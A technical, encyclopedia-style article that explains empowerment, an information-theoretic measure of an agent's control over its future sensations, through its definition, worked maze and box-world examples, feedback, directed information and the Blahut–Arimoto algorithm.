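# Empowerment: measuring and using an agent's control over its future states

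## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how much control an agent has over what it will later sense. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose utility function, a score for situations that does not depend on any particular task. Researchers have since used it to pick out useful states in simulated worlds, to reward learning agents that have no task, and to train assistants that leave people with more options.

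Suppose a robot in a maze is waiting for an errand and does not know where it will have to go. It can wait at the end of a blind corridor or at a junction near the middle. Its next few moves could take it to many different places from the junction, but only back along the corridor from the dead end, so most people would pick the junction even without knowing the possible errands. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who faces a penalty kick, knows nothing about the kicker, and so stands in the middle of the goal.

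Empowerment depends on how many future states an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues started from the idea of "mobility" in the board game Othello, where players try to keep many moves open to them. Counting the available actions overstates an agent's control when several actions have the same result. The robot at the end of the corridor can push against each of the three walls, but each time it stays where it is. A count also misleads when one action can have several results, because a robot whose wheels slip cannot rely on getting the result it chose. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes an agent with a hundred actions that all look the same to it afterwards. That agent has no control, whereas an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states, and can tell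 them apart, has two futures to choose from.

Whether two results differ depends on what the agent can sense. If an agent senses only which page is open, turning the page with its left hand has the same result as turning it with its right. If it also feels its hands, the results differ. Klyubin and colleagues therefore model a loop in which the agent senses something and acts, the action changes the rest of the world, and the changed world determines what the agent senses next. Control adds to empowerment only if the agent perceives its effects. For example, a patient's ability to make a certain neuron fire adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if a neurosurgeon can see the effect but the patient never perceives it, even indirectly.

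### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The definition needs three quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with ten equally likely values has about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

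$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If somebody sets a light switch by tossing a fair coin, the switch and the lamp share 1 bit of information, since the position of the switch determines whether the lamp is on. If the wire is broken, they share 0 bits.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input could achieve. The channel itself is the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each output given each input, and the capacity is

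$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Suppose the person at the switch leaves it on nine times out of ten. The mutual information between switch and lamp falls to 0.47 bits, because the lamp's state is now easy to guess in advance. The capacity is still 1 bit, because the person could have left the switch on and off equally often. Capacity depends only on the wiring, while mutual information also depends on how the person uses the switch.

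### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the agent's own body and surroundings as such a channel, with actions going in at one end and sensations coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} \sum_{a_t^n,\,s_{t+n}} p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)\,p(a_t^n)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)}{\sum_{a'} p(s_{t+n} \mid a')\,p(a')}$$

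The symbol $A_t^n$ stands for a sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ for what the agent senses when the sequence ends. The number $n$ is the horizon. In this basic form the sequence is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance.

The term $p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)$ is the channel, the probability of each sensed state given each action sequence. Physics, walls, motors and sensors determine it, and it stays fixed during the calculation. The term $p(a_t^n)$ is the source distribution, the probability that the agent would choose each sequence. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) states that only this distribution can vary in the search for the maximum.

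The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of a sensed state after one particular sequence, divided by its average probability over all the sequences the agent might have chosen. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and choosing that sequence made no difference to how likely the state was. If the sequence makes the state eight times as likely as it is on average, the logarithm is 3. The sum averages these logarithms, and the maximum is the largest average that any source distribution gives.

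Empowerment is calculated with actions chosen independently of what the agent senses. If an agent opens an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, its action is correlated with the rain it later feels, although umbrellas do not cause rain. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish such a correlation from an effect, because it is symmetric in its two variables. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, deal with this by cutting the link from sensing to acting and selecting actions with an independent random source. Any information about that source that later appears in the sensors must have come through the actions.

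As written, the formula gives one number for the agent's general situation. To compare places, one fixes the starting state $s$ and computes the capacity from there:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is again the whole action sequence and $S'$ the state sensed at the end. Repeating this for every state produces a map, the empowerment landscape.

### Counting the states within reach

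In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula shrinks to something that one can work out by hand. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. Start from $I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$. Once the sequence is known, so is the outcome, and the second term is zero. What remains is to make $H(S')$ as large as possible, and entropy is largest when all the possible values are equally likely. The agent can arrange that: for each state within reach it takes one sequence that leads there, and it gives all these sequences the same probability. If $R(s)$ is the set of sensed states that the agent can reach from $s$, then

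$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 |R(s)|$$

Empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Doubling that number adds one bit, and an agent with only one possible outcome has zero empowerment, however many actions it can perform.

An agent's empowerment can be much lower than its number of action sequences would suggest. Suppose an agent on an open, unbounded grid can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and senses only its own position. Over five steps it has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ different action sequences, which would give 11.61 bits if each led to a different cell. But it can reach only cells at most five steps away. There is 1 cell at distance zero and there are $4k$ cells at each distance $k \geq 1$, so it can reach $1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 61$ cells. This agrees with the general formula $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ that Klyubin and colleagues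 give for $n$ steps. The agent's empowerment is therefore $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid.

Walls make empowerment vary from cell to cell. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the same agent moves through a maze of 10 by 10 cells, and its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cells to 5.52 bits in the best. Raising 2 to these powers gives 11 and 46 reachable cells. A robot waiting for its errand would therefore have about four times as many destinations within five steps if it waited in the best cell rather than the worst. With a horizon of one step, empowerment ranges only from 1 to 2.32 bits, or from 2 to 5 cells, because only the walls touching the agent's own cell matter.

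Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the average length of the shortest paths from each cell to every other cell. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance, so a calculation covering only ten steps roughly located the centre of the whole maze. This agreement is not guaranteed. Salge and colleagues point out that a world can change its character just beyond the horizon, outside the range of the calculation, and that nobody had worked out for which worlds the agreement holds.

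If actions sometimes misfire, counting cells no longer works and the maximum has to be found numerically. The interpretation stays much the same, though. Jung and colleagues informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states, where overlapping outcomes count for less than non-overlapping ones.

### What an agent could do and what it does

The maximum in the definition may look like a technicality. Its effect shows on the open grid if the agent picks each of its 3,125 sequences with equal probability. Of these, 221 bring it back to the cell where it began, and exactly one takes it five cells east. The far cells therefore come up rarely, and the mutual information between sequence and final position is only about 5.07 bits, against a capacity of 5.93. (These figures are a direct count, for illustration.)

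The gap can be much wider. Jung and colleagues imagine a state with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine lead to one outcome and the last to another. Choosing evenly among the actions yields roughly 0.08 bits (converted from the paper's natural-logarithm units). The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent could choose the last action half the time and so make the two outcomes equally likely. They also computed a small example with a trap, a state that no action leads out of. From the state next to the trap, the agent can always secure either of two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Under an even choice, the mutual information falls as the horizon grows, to about 0.2 bits at five steps, because nearly all of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap.

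There are therefore two quantities, which the literature has not always distinguished. Potential empowerment is the capacity, the most mutual information that any choice of actions could achieve from a given state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular policy (a rule for choosing actions) actually achieves, and it can equal but never exceed the potential value. The names come from Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, who credit the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy, where the second quantity is called "actualized empowerment". Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "on-policy empowerment". *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls it simply "empowerment", so readers have to check whether each paper's formula takes a maximum. Below, "empowerment" alone means potential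 empowerment.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there. A hiker who seeks effective empowerment takes a different trail on each outing, so an observer who learns which trail the hiker picked can predict where the hiker will end up. The second hiker exercises the control that the first only has. An agent that always stays at the peak has the highest potential empowerment possible on the mountain, but its effective empowerment there is zero because its actions never vary.

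The source distribution that attains the capacity differs from the policy of an agent that seeks empowerment. In the maze cell with the highest empowerment, this distribution spreads its probability evenly over 46 destinations, but an agent that wants to remain highly empowered would stay in that cell. Salge and colleagues stress that the calculation concerns how the agent could affect the world, and that the agent need not carry out any of the actions considered. The calculation also doesn't depend on how the agent normally behaves. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind, the body in its surroundings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the same distinction to people, separating the distribution in the formula from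 the policy by which a person pursues goals.

### Intrinsic reward and curiosity

A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually a designer writes the reward with a task in mind, such as points for winning a game. An agent can compute an intrinsic reward from its own interaction with its world, without an outside task. Belikov adds that an intrinsic reward must not use hidden properties of the environment. Empowerment can serve as an intrinsic reward because the channel from actions to sensations involves no goal. The agent receives more reward in states where its actions could have more effect on what it later senses.

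Curiosity, the better-known intrinsic motive, rewards learning rather than control. In the models of artificial curiosity that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s, the agent earns reward for situations from which it can still learn, so it avoids both fully predictable situations and those too random to learn from. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes the later formal versions as maximising expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about its world. Once the robot has learned the whole maze, this reward runs out and curiosity gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another, while the best cell still has 5.52 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that knows little about its environment but has high empowerment where it stands is perfectly well off, as empowerment measures it. They regard empowerment as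 a complement to curiosity, suited to identifying preferred states once the local dynamics are known but not designed for exploration.

A third objective, the entropy of the states an agent visits, is easy to confuse with both. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the three in Crafter, a simple game of foraging, crafting and defence against monsters. A player who maximises entropy gets into as many different configurations of place, health and belongings as possible. A player who maximises information gain tries the least-tried actions in the least-visited configurations. A player who maximises empowerment seeks configurations that give the most choice and control over what comes next. A television showing random noise would supply plenty of entropy but no empowerment, since nothing the viewer does affects the picture.

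### Three hypotheses

Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to help explain animal behaviour as well as to serve as a tool for robots. They asked how animals cope in a world where one wrong action can kill, since death is a rare and destructive learning signal. They conjectured that some local, universal utility function guides behaviour when no more specific drive does. Salge and colleagues sorted the claims about this conjecture into three hypotheses. They wrote that neither their chapter nor the literature as a whole argued conclusively for any of them, and that the hypotheses may not suit experimental testing in their general form.

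The behavioural hypothesis is that natural evolution has produced organisms which, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose only that natural behaviour tends towards highly empowered states, not that animals compute channel capacities. Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score, and calculated from the recorded moves how much empowerment each player had experienced. Among both adults and children, players with higher totals also tended to reach more of the game's milestones. This gives the hypothesis less support than it seems to, because the total sums over all the states of the game and treats untried actions as giving little control, so a player who tries more things will score higher whatever the motive. The adults'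 milestones also rose with entropy and with information gain. An earlier experiment by Brändle and colleagues, which Lidayan and colleagues summarise, comes closer to a test of preference. Adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions available.

The evolutionary hypothesis is that natural evolution adapts organisms' bodies in ways that increase their empowerment. Senses and muscles use energy, so an actuator is wasteful if the organism cannot perceive its effects, and a sensor is wasteful if it registers nothing relevant to the organism's actions. This would explain why fish in permanently dark waters lose their eyes. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors and actuators in simulation, but they used empowerment itself as the measure of fitness, so their result shows that selection can raise empowerment when empowerment is what is selected for. A real test,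 as Salge and colleagues suggest, would evolve agents for some other objective and check whether their empowerment also rises.

The AI hypothesis is that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation and that the resulting behaviour helps with a range of goals. This is the reason for sending the robot to the junction before its errand arrives. Salge and colleagues note an exception. An agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered, so the robot would not carry out an errand to the end of the blind corridor.

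## Choosing the actions, the sensors and the horizon

A designer must specify a channel before calculating empowerment. For the robot in the maze, the designer decides which actions count as inputs, which sensors supply the output and how many steps pass before the sensors are read. The designer also decides whether the robot may react to what it senses along the way, and how much it knows about its situation. Salge and colleagues point out in their review that such choices can change the result. A bad choice often gives every state the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

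### What the agent senses

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated the effect of sensors by placing a box on the open grid from the five-step example. In two versions of the world the box is fixed, and an agent that walks into it stays where it was. In the other two the agent pushes the box ahead of it. The agent senses either its own position alone or the box's position as well. Five-step empowerment then takes these values across the grid:

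| | Agent senses only itself | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box lowers empowerment slightly in the cells around it, because it blocks some paths and puts up to three of the usual 61 cells out of reach. Whether the agent can sense the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. A pushable box that the agent can sense raises empowerment nearby to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes.

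The extra outcomes are easier to see with a shorter horizon. Suppose the box is in the next cell to the east and the agent takes two steps, so it can reach 13 cells. If it goes east and then west, it returns to its starting cell, having pushed the box one cell east. If it stays put twice, it ends in the same cell but the box has not moved. It can also reach the north-east and south-east cells with or without moving the box. An agent that senses the box therefore has 16 outcomes and 4 bits of empowerment, while one that senses only its own position has 13 outcomes and 3.70 bits.

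When the agent can push the box but not sense it, the empowerment landscape is flat. The box never obstructs the agent, so every sequence of moves takes the agent to the same cell as it would without the box. A fixed box can block the agent, which changes the readings of its position sensor even if it has no sensor for the box. Salge and colleagues note that a sensor for the pushable box gives the agent no new power over the world and only lets it distinguish results that its actions already had. A flat landscape can therefore mean that the sensors don't detect what the actions change.

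Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors, so designers can direct its behaviour by choosing which sensors to include. Salge and colleagues suggest computing empowerment from a location sensor alone if the agent should concentrate on changing its location. But an agent that could tamper with its own readings would score well whatever happened in the world.

Sensors can also be too detailed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, computed empowerment in a T-maze where one arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue indicates which is which. In a standard software version of this maze, each observation combines the agent's position, the reward and the cue's message, giving 24 possible observations. Each action leads to its own set of observations, and these sets never overlap. The mutual information between actions and observations, and therefore empowerment,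 is at its maximum from the first step and cannot reflect anything the agent later learns.

Wilson and colleagues therefore built a smaller T-maze with only four observations. They also propose computing empowerment only over the observations the agent has preferences about, such as the reward. That would remove irrelevant detail, but it would also make the measure depend on the agent's preferences, and one of the main reasons for using empowerment was that it doesn't depend on any goal.

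### Evolving sensors and actions

A designer can search for the sensors that give the most empowerment instead of choosing them by hand. Klyubin and colleagues did this in a grid world with a central source whose signal strength fell with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor had at most 20 sampling points within a square 21 cells wide around the agent, and it registered which point received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed sampling points at random and kept the five highest-scoring layouts in each generation. A layout's score was the agent's four-step empowerment at its starting place, minus a small penalty for each sampling point. The algorithm ran at least ten times for each starting place, with 1,000 generations per run.

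The best sensor gave 4.322 bits at the source and 2.807 bits at position (20,20), twenty cells away along each axis. These are the base-2 logarithms of 20 and 7. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, which would give 5.36 bits with a perfect position sensor, so the value at the source is the most that the limit of 20 sampling points allows. That limit did not matter at (20,20). Four steps there hardly change the direction or distance of the source, and even the best layout gave the agent only as much control as seven reliably distinct outcomes would.

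The layouts also switched from two dimensions to one farther from the source, though nobody had programmed them to. Near the source, the points formed a cluster that registered the agent's approximate distance and direction from it, while farther out they registered only the direction.

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed a sensor with 16 states and evolved the agent's actions. They allowed at most ten actions, each moving the agent no more than four cells along either axis. At the three starting places nearest the source, the best sets of actions reached 4 bits, the most that 16 sensor states allow, and four actions were enough. At the three farther places, the best value was 2.807 bits. All six places reached 4 bits when longer jumps were allowed, so the difference had come from the limit on how far each action could move the agent.

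Repeated runs produced many different, equally good sets of actions, but the best sensor layouts at four of the six places hardly changed between runs. Salge and colleagues report the explanation that an agent cannot choose the form in which its surroundings present information, so its sensors have to fit that form, but that it can make full use of many different sets of actions by combining the actions into suitable sequences.

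Both experiments suggest an easy check. Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sensor states or the logarithm of the number of action sequences. If the computed value equals the smaller of these two limits in every place, it reflects the choice of actions, sensors and horizon and contains no information about the places.

### How far ahead to look

The only walls that affect one-step empowerment are those of the agent's own cell. An agent in the middle of a closed, three-by-three-cell room therefore has 5 possible outcomes, the same as an agent on an open plain. Over two steps, the agent in the room has 9 possible outcomes, compared with 13 on the plain.

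A longer horizon takes in more of the surroundings, but the benefit eventually stops. Klyubin and colleagues computed the values for horizons of up to ten steps in the maze of 10 by 10 cells. Salge and colleagues describe the limiting case in the last row.

| Horizon (steps) | Worst cell (bits) | Best cell (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 2.12 |
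| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

In a connected maze of 100 cells, the shortest path between any two cells is at most 99 steps, so an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from any starting point. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, everywhere in the maze. The robot waiting for its errand would have no empowerment gradient to follow from the blind corridor to the junction, although waiting at the junction would still save it time.

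Sensors that record every past action also make empowerment the same everywhere. Each of the 3,125 five-step action sequences would leave a different record. The agent's empowerment would be 11.61 bits both at the junction and in the dead end, since pushing against a wall would change the record even if the agent did not move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world and have to act through figures with limited knowledge and power. How much to limit an agent's power and resolution was still an open question when they wrote.

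When the horizon is too short, the empowerment landscape does not reflect things known to matter. In the box world, every cell more than five steps from the box has the same five-step empowerment, as if the box did not exist. Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and colleagues found that the relation between empowerment and an agent's centrality among all possible states no longer held when the box was beyond the horizon.

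In some systems, a longer horizon adds little. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) analyses linear systems with Gaussian noise that the agent observes only partially. In these systems, only a recent window of the control signal contributes effectively to the capacity, and most of the information in earlier signals is irrelevant to the future state. A designer can therefore limit the horizon to the length of that window.

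The designer also chooses whether to read the sensors only at the end or throughout the sequence of actions. The basic definition reads them only at the end, but Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that the output could also be the whole sequence of sensed states. On the open grid, this would raise five-step empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits, because every sequence of moves traces a different path. Much of the increase would come from distinguishing between routes to the same cell.

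### Acting with and without feedback

The calculations so far are open-loop, with every action fixed in advance. Salge and colleagues kept to this form because treating a whole sequence as a single action makes the computation much simpler. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. In a deterministic world, feedback doesn't change which states the agent can reach if the agent knows its starting state and the rules, because it can already predict everything it will sense along the way.

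This changes when outcomes are random. For example, a robot goes through a door and arrives in one of three rooms with equal probability. Every room has an unlit lamp and the same three switches, but a different switch lights the lamp in each room. The robot must press exactly one switch. It knows the wiring and can see which room it is in. The final reading is whether the lamp is lit.

If the robot chooses a switch before it goes through the door, the lamp lights with probability one third whichever switch it chose, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If it can look before choosing, it can light the lamp or leave it dark, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. The input to the channel is then a rule for acting, such as "press the switch that works in this room", instead of a fixed list of movements.

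*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world in which the open-loop calculation leads an agent to the wrong place. An open square adjoins a narrow corridor, and the square's cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down moves are. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it may remain stuck for a long time. Safe moves also fail occasionally, so an agent that moves without observing its surroundings soon loses track of which colour it is on.

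Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the action sequences grew longer, so an agent that relied on it would wait in the corridor. An agent that observes its position as it moves can cross the square safely, and theirs learned to do so. They argue that its closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the horizon, which would make the centre of the square a better place to be than the corridor. In a world with chance events, open-loop empowerment may fall with a longer horizon only because the calculation doesn't let the agent respond to what it observes.

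They also trained agents in grids where random pushes disturbed every step. In a world of four rooms, 25 cells wide, an agent that followed fixed sequences of 25 steps achieved control equivalent to about 4.7 distinct end states, while one that could react achieved about 45.9. On an open grid 6 cells wide, with 6 steps, the figures were 2.7 and 5.8. These figures come from trained networks and are not exact capacities, so part of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned. Still, the gap is far too wide to fit the earlier expectation that feedback would hardly matter, at least in noisy worlds like these.

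### Directed information

When an agent's actions respond to what it senses, ordinary mutual information no longer measures its control. Suppose the robot among the three rooms always lights the lamp. Its choice of switch depends entirely on the room, so the mutual information between its actions and what it senses is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. All of that information has passed from the room to the robot. The lamp is lit every time, so knowing the robot's actions would not improve a prediction made from the room alone.

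Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only what passes from the actions to the sensations. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used it to bring feedback into the study of empowerment. For $n$ actions and the $n$ sensed states that follow them, it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; S_i \mid S_{1:i-1})$$

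Each term measures how much information the actions up to step $i$ provide about the state sensed at that step, beyond what the earlier sensed states provide. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies, including those that react to what the agent senses.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) restate a conservation law: the mutual information between the action and sensation sequences equals the directed information from actions to sensations plus the directed information from sensations to actions. For the robot that always lights the lamp, the directed information is 0 bits from actions to sensations and 1.58 bits from sensations to actions. If the robot instead tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to light the lamp, the directed information from actions to sensations rises to its maximum of 1 bit.

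Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as its capacity to be influenced by what it observes, and they prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. They also extend directed information to arbitrary stretches of time. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out the resulting definition, whose formula makes the designer's choices explicit: a window of actions, a window of observations and the set of agents over which to take the maximum.

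For the same sequence of readings, closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* explains that this is because a fixed sequence of actions is one of the policies over which the closed-loop calculation maximizes. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion that builds up the directed information step by step.

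How much feedback adds depends on what the sensor reading includes. If it includes the room as well as the lamp, a robot that picks its switch in advance already has 0.92 bits. It can achieve this by pressing the three switches equally often, since the room and the state of the lamp together give some information about which switch it pressed. Looking before choosing then adds only 0.08 bits. Capdepuy separates two benefits of knowing the state of the environment. The agent can better distinguish the effects of its actions, which here raises empowerment from 0 to 0.92 bits. It can also choose actions that suit the state, which brings the total to 1 bit.

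### What the agent knows about its situation

An agent that has just switched itself on may know how its world works without knowing where in that world it is. Its empowerment then depends on how finely it can tell one situation from another. Let $R$ be the full state of the world and $K$ a context, meaning whatever the agent can recognise about that state from its sensors and memory. The contextual value is the capacity in each context, averaged over how often each context occurs:

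$$\mathcal{E}(K) = \sum_k p(k)\,\mathcal{E}(k)$$

Replacing $K$ with $R$ gives the average state-dependent value $\mathcal{E}(R)$, for an agent that always knows the full state. At the other extreme is the context-free value $\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}}$. To find it, one first averages the channels of all states into a single channel, and then computes the capacity of that. Salge and colleagues give the inequality, which they credit to Capdepuy:

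$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathcal{E}(K) \le \mathcal{E}(R)$$

It holds because averaging channels blurs their outcomes together, and the capacity of an average channel cannot exceed the average of the capacities.

Suppose the robot is already inside one of the three rooms and the lamp is the only reading. Its empowerment is 0 bits if it cannot tell the rooms apart and 1 bit if it can tell all three apart. If one room is red and the other two are white and look identical, the robot has 1 bit in the red room. In a white room, it knows that the red room's switch will not work and that each of the other two works half the time, which gives 0.32 bits. Since it is in the red room a third of the time, its contextual empowerment is 0.55 bits.

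A context-free value can therefore be near zero even when the agent has good control in every state. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the same point about the general definition, which does not account for how an action's influence varies from state to state. The maze landscape avoids this problem by computing a separate capacity for each starting cell.

But the agent does not need to recognise everything. If the rooms also had different wallpaper that was unrelated to the wiring, the robot could ignore it and lose no empowerment. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the one that reaches $\mathcal{E}(R)$ with the lowest entropy, so it keeps only the differences that affect what the agent's actions do. They report that Klyubin and colleagues showed in 2008 how to construct contexts from data.

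### The control an agent has and the control it believes it has

Even an agent that recognises its situation may be wrong about what its actions do. Wilson and colleagues distinguish two values of empowerment, which use different probabilities for the channel. Objective empowerment uses the real probabilities of each observation after each action, and measures the control the agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. The two values are equal when the beliefs are accurate.

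If somebody cuts the wires to the lamps without the robot's knowledge, the robot's subjective empowerment stays at 1 bit while its objective empowerment falls to 0. If the robot wrongly believes that working lamps are broken, its subjective empowerment is 0 and its objective empowerment is 1 bit. A robot that seeks high subjective empowerment may therefore be drawn to places where its model overestimates its control. One can detect this error by letting the robot act and checking whether the predicted results occur.

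Neither value exactly measures what an agent can actually do, which Wilson and colleagues call true empowerment. They have no working definition of it, but one would have to account for the agent's mistaken beliefs and for how its goals restrict what it would choose. Gregor and colleagues raised a related objection in 2016, that an option is of no use to an agent that cannot learn how to use it.

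Wilson and colleagues computed subjective empowerment in their small T-maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, and it cannot leave an arm once it enters. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action and visiting the cue as another, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. After the agent enters an arm, every action gives the same observation, so its empowerment is 0. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits.

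Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases empowerment. This is true of the value they computed, but reading the cue does not move the cheese. Someone who knew the cheese's location from the beginning would also calculate 1.585 bits at the start, because left, right and the cue would already have three different results. The gain comes from a finer context, as with the robot that learns to tell its rooms apart. The experiment does not test what happens when an agent's model is wrong, because they set the agent's beliefs about the maze's transitions to the true ones.

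### Why the channel must come from intervention

A designer who does not know the channel may try to estimate it from records of past behaviour. As the umbrella example showed, such records can suggest control that the agent does not have. They can also hide control, as when a robot always lights the lamp in its room. Because the robot never tried the other two switches in any room, the records contain no evidence that it could have left the lamp dark.

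The channel has to describe what would happen if something outside the loop set the action. Salge and colleagues follow Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one deliberately changes a variable and observes what follows. They write the channel as $p(s \mid \hat{a})$, where the hat marks an action set by intervention. In practice, the agent can act at random for a while, so that its actions don't depend on what it senses. The umbrella would then open in any weather, and the apparent control over the rain would disappear. The robot in the rooms would sometimes press a switch that does not work, and the measurement would show its full bit of control.

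Salge and colleagues also accept ordinary observations if one can rule out both a common cause of the action and the sensor reading, and any influence of the reading on the action. An agent that reacts to its surroundings usually violates the second condition, so a score that changes when the agent acts at random suggests that the original channel was not causal. Given interventional probabilities for every action sequence, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the channel's capacity.

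## Calculating empowerment in small, noisy worlds

Suppose a robot faces a closed door with a stiff latch and has two actions. "Wait" always leaves the door shut, and "push" opens it half the time. The robot senses only whether the door is open. It can reach two states, so the counting rule for deterministic worlds would give 1 bit. Its actual empowerment is lower because it cannot reliably open the door.

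The counting rule assumes that $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero, but here every push leaves one bit of uncertainty. To make "open" and "shut" equally likely, the robot would have to push every time, and the mutual information would then be 0 bits because its action never varied. The best source distribution balances varied outcomes against the noise that comes with them. Unless the channel is symmetric, this distribution usually makes neither the actions nor the outcomes equally likely.

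### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In 1972, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method for finding this balance. Salge and colleagues described how to use it to calculate empowerment. In the steps below, $a$ may be a single action or a sequence of actions, and $p_k(a)$ is its probability after $k$ updates.

1. Give every action a positive probability $p_0(a)$. Equal probabilities are the usual choice.
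2. Compute the average outcome, $q_k(s) = \sum_a p_k(a)\,p(s \mid a)$.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes differ from that average (for a continuous sensor the sum becomes an integral):
$$d_k(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{q_k(s)}$$
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$.
5. Divide the results by their total, so that they again sum to one. These are the new probabilities $p_{k+1}(a)$.
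6. Estimate the empowerment as the average score, $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$, using the current probabilities and scores. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

An action with distinctive outcomes takes probability from the others. As it becomes more common, the average outcome moves towards that action's outcomes, which lowers the action's score. The process settles when every action still in use has the same score.

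For the door, choosing "wait" and "push" equally often gives a 0.25 chance of "open" and a 0.75 chance of "shut". "Wait" scores $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 0.415 bits, and "push" scores 0.208 bits, so the average is 0.311 bits. Multiplying the starting probability of 0.5 by $2^{0.415} = 1.333$ for "wait" and $2^{0.208} = 1.155$ for "push" gives weights of 0.667 and 0.577. Dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.536 for "wait" and 0.464 for "push".

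| Updates | Probability of "wait" | Probability of "push" | Score of "wait" | Score of "push" | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
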